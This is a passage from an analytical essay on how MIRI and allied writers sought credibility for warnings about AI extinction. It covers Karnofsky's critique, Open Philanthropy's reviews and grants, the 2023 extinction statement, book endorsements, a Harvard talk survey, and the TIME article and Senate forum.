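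In the comments under Karnofsky's post, Yudkowsky wrote of his own past, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Muehlhauser, who had no management experience either, said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. One commenter worried that because the institute had not used well-known books on running a non-profit, it might also have neglected the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This is a reasonable initial suspicion, but someone can run an organization badly and still be right about AI.

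On tools and agents, Yudkowsky replied that calling a program a "tool" makes it sound safer in English without making the mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator in the thread answered from experience that he often wrote a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Companies have since built AI agents in large numbers, so his experience was a better guide than Karnofsky's view that tools were the default. Karnofsky could still be right that tools would have been safer.

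The institute has answered few outside critics as fully as it answered Karnofsky, and he won that answer with arguments. But he had also asked to see approval from people who were already respected, which better arguments alone could not supply.

### The turn to mathematics

In April 2013 the institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research on safe AI (MIRI, 2013). Research groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun outreach on AI with "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match".

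Mathematics offered a way around that disadvantage. Academics have to accept several disputed assumptions before they can take an essay on AI risk seriously, but a mathematician can quickly understand a well-stated problem and enjoy working on it even if she thinks the worry about AI is silly. This had already happened with a draft result that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on within hours of MIRI posting it.

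One of these problems concerns a program that can rewrite its own code but approves a new version only after proving that it is safe. A program that reasons by formal proof can't, in general, prove that its own proofs are reliable, so it is unclear how it could ever approve a successor that reasons in the same way. People can find this problem interesting without having an opinion about human extinction.

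MIRI did not list Karnofsky's critique among its reasons. It also believed it was better placed than anyone else to do this research, so it might have made the same choice without his critique.

Some people with credentials took part in the first year, though most were junior. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), 35 researchers attended its five workshops, of whom 15 had doctorates and three were assistant professors or above. Almost all were under 30. Soares attended after using a list of textbooks on MIRI's website to improve his mathematics. The part of the review on MIRI's less technical work lists four papers written for journals, two of them already published, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed book.

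Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. He took this as good news, since it meant MIRI could present its work in terms academics would recognise. The overlap also fits Gregory Lewis's complaint that rationalists announce ideas specialists have already discussed.

When Muehlhauser talked to the leading researchers MIRI wanted to work with, perhaps their most common complaint was that its work was not formal or clear enough. They may have been too polite to mention degrees, but the complaint is believable, because MIRI was trying to spend less time on formal, clear write-ups. One paper had taken its researchers about two months. MIRI therefore tried having Yudkowsky roughly describe a problem in a Facebook group and having other people turn his notes into LessWrong posts. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013),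 the record of a discussion with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky says he needs to describe his open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft". This left more time for research, but professors were unlikely to look for mathematics on Facebook or LessWrong.

When Soares answered questions as MIRI's new director, under the name So8res, he said he expected the biggest change under his leadership to be "more engagement with the academic mainstream".

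### What academic reviewers thought

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, which in 2016 assessed the quality of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI to pick five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Amodei, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. An Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

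Most reviewers found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the reviewer of one paper thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy judged the total output to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervisor would have made such a student much more productive. That difference may be the clearest measure of what MIRI's researchers lost by working outside a university.

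MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its research had made real progress. If that prediction was right, the poor reviews are almost no evidence about the research, because they were about equally likely either way. But in that case academic review could not have certified the research either, even though MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because it expected academics to find it easy to assess. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and acknowledged that its explanations might be weak.

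Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. It valued MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals, but thought MIRI communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Some readers of MIRI's papers would therefore already have had a poor impression of MIRI from the way it communicated.

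A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding had reviewed one of its results very positively. The result was a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The views of most of its advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it had made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

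Open Philanthropy had money, time, expert advisers and sympathy for MIRI's cause, but it still couldn't tell how valuable MIRI's research was by reading it. It raised MIRI's funding from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year partly because of one respected person's opinion. If an organisation like this relies on credentials, it is understandable that newspaper readers do too.

MIRI eventually lost confidence in its own research. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon quotes Soares's verdict from December 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed". Soares meant that the research no longer looked likely to make AI safe. He was not judging whether it had won MIRI respect.

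### One sentence and several hundred names

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement supported self-taught writers' warning, and they have relied on it ever since. It was not their own project, since the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has a doctorate in computer science.

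Hendrycks deliberately left arguments and policies out of the statement. He told the New York Times, in remarks reprinted by the website TechYes, that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He wanted to correct the belief that only a handful of people in AI were worried, when many said in private that they were. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* describes the aim as creating "common knowledge", meaning that people who share a worry know this about one another. A researcher who thinks she is alone may keep quiet to protect her reputation, but she has less to fear when she sees famous colleagues on a public list. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the project, expresses the hope that it would widen the range of opinions people could voice without seeming extreme.

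According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduces the most prominent of them by their credentials:

- Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing
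- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI
- Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic
- David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, who helped create famous AI systems

The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. No leader of Meta signed.

A professor of AI complained in an article published by Stuff (2023) that the signatories had described no concrete way in which extinction might happen. He had met many of them and considered them among the field's most reputable scientists, but their eminence did not satisfy him, and he wanted an argument, much as a rationalist would.

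The statement offers only names, so it would violate the argument norm if that norm applied to every listener. But Yudkowsky defended a less strict version in 2007, under which people who can't follow an argument may rely on authority. The statement was useful to them, because a layperson learns much more from an expert's endorsement than from his own reading of the argument. The names were also direct evidence against the idea that only cranks worry about AI, which is a claim about who worries.

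Even so, the statement is easy to misread because it shows who signed but not who refused or how many other researchers disagreed. A survey that counts everyone's answers gives a better picture of the field. Some signatories, such as Altman and Hassabis, were not fully independent of Yudkowsky, who had influenced the founders of both their companies. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are more persuasive because they had built their reputations on the technology and had little to gain from alarming people about it.

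The wording is also much weaker than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could sign it, since most people would want governments to prevent a one-in-fifty chance of everyone dying. A writer who cites the signatories in support of near-certain doom is attributing a stronger claim to them than the one they signed.

The statement's effect is hard to measure. In July 2023 pollsters put its exact wording to 1,001 American voters, and 70% agreed with it. But the centre's own press release cites an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future. To Bourgon, the statement and Hinton and Bengio's public comments seemed pivotal in getting people in the field to take extinction more seriously. However, he also thought the release of ChatGPT had changed what many groups were willing to discuss. Any effect on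 public discussion may not have lasted. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, introducing an interview with Soares in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, recalls that people soon began using AI for work and birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world.

### Endorsements for a book

In 2012, Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI had neglected to collect impressive endorsements. It did collect them for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier and the actor Stephen Fry. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in his endorsement that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction but thought precautions were sensible.

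Most of these people are not specialists in how AI systems learn. By Nathan Ballantyne's standard, Bernanke's prize is no evidence of whether a superhuman machine would be hostile. But his endorsement does suggest that an intelligent and cautious man read the book without finding it ridiculous, which may be all a hesitant buyer or busy official wants to know. Publishers print only the favourable replies, so a layperson should discount the list like any other set of book-jacket endorsements.

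*Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner's personal essay, describes how such names help. The campaigner used to ignore governments, thinking them incapable of acting sensibly about AI, but now finds that some people in government will listen. The essay gives the 2023 statement, the book's endorsements and Hinton's Nobel Prize as reasons. This is one person's account, and campaigners tend to notice the meetings that go well, but some of the book's reviewers wrote similar things. One took Yudkowsky seriously partly because Hinton and Bengio did.

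### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares made his case to about 180 people at Harvard, who also answered a survey. He had been due to give a similar talk a month earlier at the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson (2026) invited him and promised an "extremely lively" question session.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an event at which Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than older kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

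Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it could only move by a whole range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down.

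People's familiarity with the subject made a large difference. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

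The groups had started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts did not change theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. The experts may also have heard the arguments before and made up their minds. A sceptic would add that newcomers are easier to persuade of anything, as Wood and colleagues found in their experiment on what people know.

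Ten people are too few to settle this. The other 79 people moved up 37% of the time. If the experts had been equally likely to move up, the chance that none of them would is about 1%:

(1 − 29/79)¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

So the experts probably did differ from the audience as a whole. But if they were only as likely to move up as people who knew a great deal, the chance is about 8%:

(1 − 7/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

It is therefore possible that they reacted like other well-informed people. Their apparent movement in the opposite direction rests on two individuals.

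Soares gave the talk, had a book to sell and co-wrote the study. To their credit, Kestin and Soares published the experts' results along with everyone else's and listed many of the study's weaknesses. The most obvious weakness is that people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the wording of the 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

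The audience was also less academic than the setting suggests. Only 25 of the 89 were students, teachers or staff at a university, and 13 of the others were retired. Respondents may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after an hour with Soares, although the survey was anonymous. They answered the second survey that same evening, so the study can't show whether the change lasted.

Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had truly updated their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour's discussion made newcomers too sure of their own judgement, as popular science articles did in Scharrer's experiments. Someone who has heard a good talk about AI knows more than before but still can't tell which objections a specialist would have pressed harder.

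The evening followed the argument norm more closely than anything else in these campaigns, because a speaker without a doctorate made his case and answered objections to it. But Harvard's Division of Science co-hosted the event, and some listeners may have reasoned that Harvard would not invite a crank. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the setting, researchers would have to stage the same talk in an ordinary hall or have a professor deliver it.

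### TIME magazine and the Senate

In March 2023 Yudkowsky made his case to general readers in TIME magazine. Others had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but he argued for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. According to Bourgon, the article was TIME's most visited page for a week.

Traffic shows only that people opened the article, since an outrageous article can attract as many visitors as a convincing one. Yudkowsky later clarified his meaning in notes on Twitter, which LessWrong's copy of the article includes, but most of TIME's readers presumably never saw them. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate these dangers, commented under Bourgon's post that the group had measured the article's effect on readers and found the numbers "actually pretty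 good". Another commenter thought the article's tone unprofessional and hoped that Yudkowsky would adopt Bourgon's calmer style. Both could be right, since readers can find a writer abrasive and still come away worried.

The response encouraged MIRI to change direction. Bourgon writes that the public and policymakers were more receptive than MIRI had expected, and that by then it had little hope of solving the technical problem in time. MIRI prioritized policy and communications, and sought an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans. In 2013 it had judged that more outreach might add little and that universities could do it with more prestige. When it returned to outreach ten years later, it still lacked that prestige.

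Politicians were already listening in 2023, when Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's forums on AI. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe, and senators and their staff took notes. MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of that year. But asking for a number does not commit a politician to act on it, and private meetings with legislators leave so little public record that outsiders can rarely tell what came of them.

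In 2025 Soares advised others who fear AI to speak with more courage. He thought that listeners adopt the speaker's attitude, so they accept the worry more easily from someone who treats it as serious and widely shared than from someone who seems ashamed of it. The experiments on confident advisers partly support him, but they also show how much trust such a speaker can lose by being wrong. Soares's advice is safest for speakers who are as open about what they don't know as they are about their fear.

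### Answers for readers who want the details

Yudkowsky and Soares also published long answers to objections on a website that accompanies their book. A newspaper article or a Senate forum has no room for such answers, and several reviewers thought the book left out too many of them.

A discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how people use the site. The book argues that engineers can practise only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that what they learn may fail on the first AI strong enough to do so. One participant agreed that the two situations differ but doubted that the difference had to matter. He pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another participant referred him to the site's page on this question as the best statement of the other side, but guessed that it would not resolve their disagreement.

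For a reader who can follow such an exchange, the site is more useful than famous endorsements. It also lets critics quote a definite position, which Karnofsky complained in 2012 that he could not do. But a layperson who finds a confident answer to every objection may conclude that the objections have failed, when he has seen only that the authors replied. To judge whether the replies succeed, he would need to read the critics' responses to them, and few people have the time.

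MIRI's move towards the public also drew objections from readers of Bourgon's post. One asked why an organisation that wanted to convince decision-makers published its main views on LessWrong and not in peer-reviewed journals. Another answered that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than placing an article in the media, and that LessWrong posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. A third replied that MIRI had held these views for decades, so it had had plenty of time to publish in journals, and that experts judge journal articles, while blog posts are judged by strangers who often can't tell truth from convincing nonsense. The third reader's reply is a good one where suitable journals exist, but for much of MIRI's history there were few for this subject.

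### Audience, effect and cost

The campaigns reached very different audiences, and the best measurements come from the smallest one.

| Approach | Audience | Evidence of an effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Specialists and a few funders | $4.25 million in two grants, but mostly unimpressed reviewers | Most of MIRI's effort from 2013 to 2020 |
| Famous names | Newspaper readers and officials | Testimony from campaigners and MIRI | No reasons given, and a weaker claim than the writers' own |
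| Harvard talk | About 180 people | 29 of 89 estimates up and six down the same evening | An hour for each small audience |
| Direct appeals | TIME's readers, senators and visitors to the book's website | Web traffic, an invitation to the Senate and one favourable study | Complaints about tone, and less time for research |

The figures in the table are not comparable because grants, page views and changes of opinion are different things. The approaches also overlapped with rapid progress in AI. MIRI could hardly have attracted senators with Yudkowsky's article in 2013, however well he had written it.

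Some approaches also conflicted. Researchers wanted formal, modest papers, while Yudkowsky's bluntest writing attracted the most readers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy feared that MIRI's manner was driving researchers away from the subject. In 2023 hundreds of people in AI signed the statement on extinction. Either the damage was smaller than Open Philanthropy thought, or more of them would have spoken up sooner if the best-known advocate had been someone else.

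MIRI has found it hard to learn from its past campaigns. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone speaking for the organisation said it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its handling of the book gave donors only a little evidence of its chances.

Ballantyne's advice about trespassing suggests that laypeople would have gained more from specialists who publicly checked the argument for extinction step by step and reported where it failed. The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers checked the mathematics, not that argument, and the people who signed the 2023 statement or praised the book did not have to check anything. In a note to Bourgon's strategy, one member of MIRI's staff came close to proposing such a check. The staff member disagreed with putting public communication ahead of research, and wanted MIRI to write technical arguments, preferably supported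 by experiments, for governments' scientific advisers, regulators and the people who run AI companies. Those readers could check the work, and legislators who can't do so themselves already rely on some of them.
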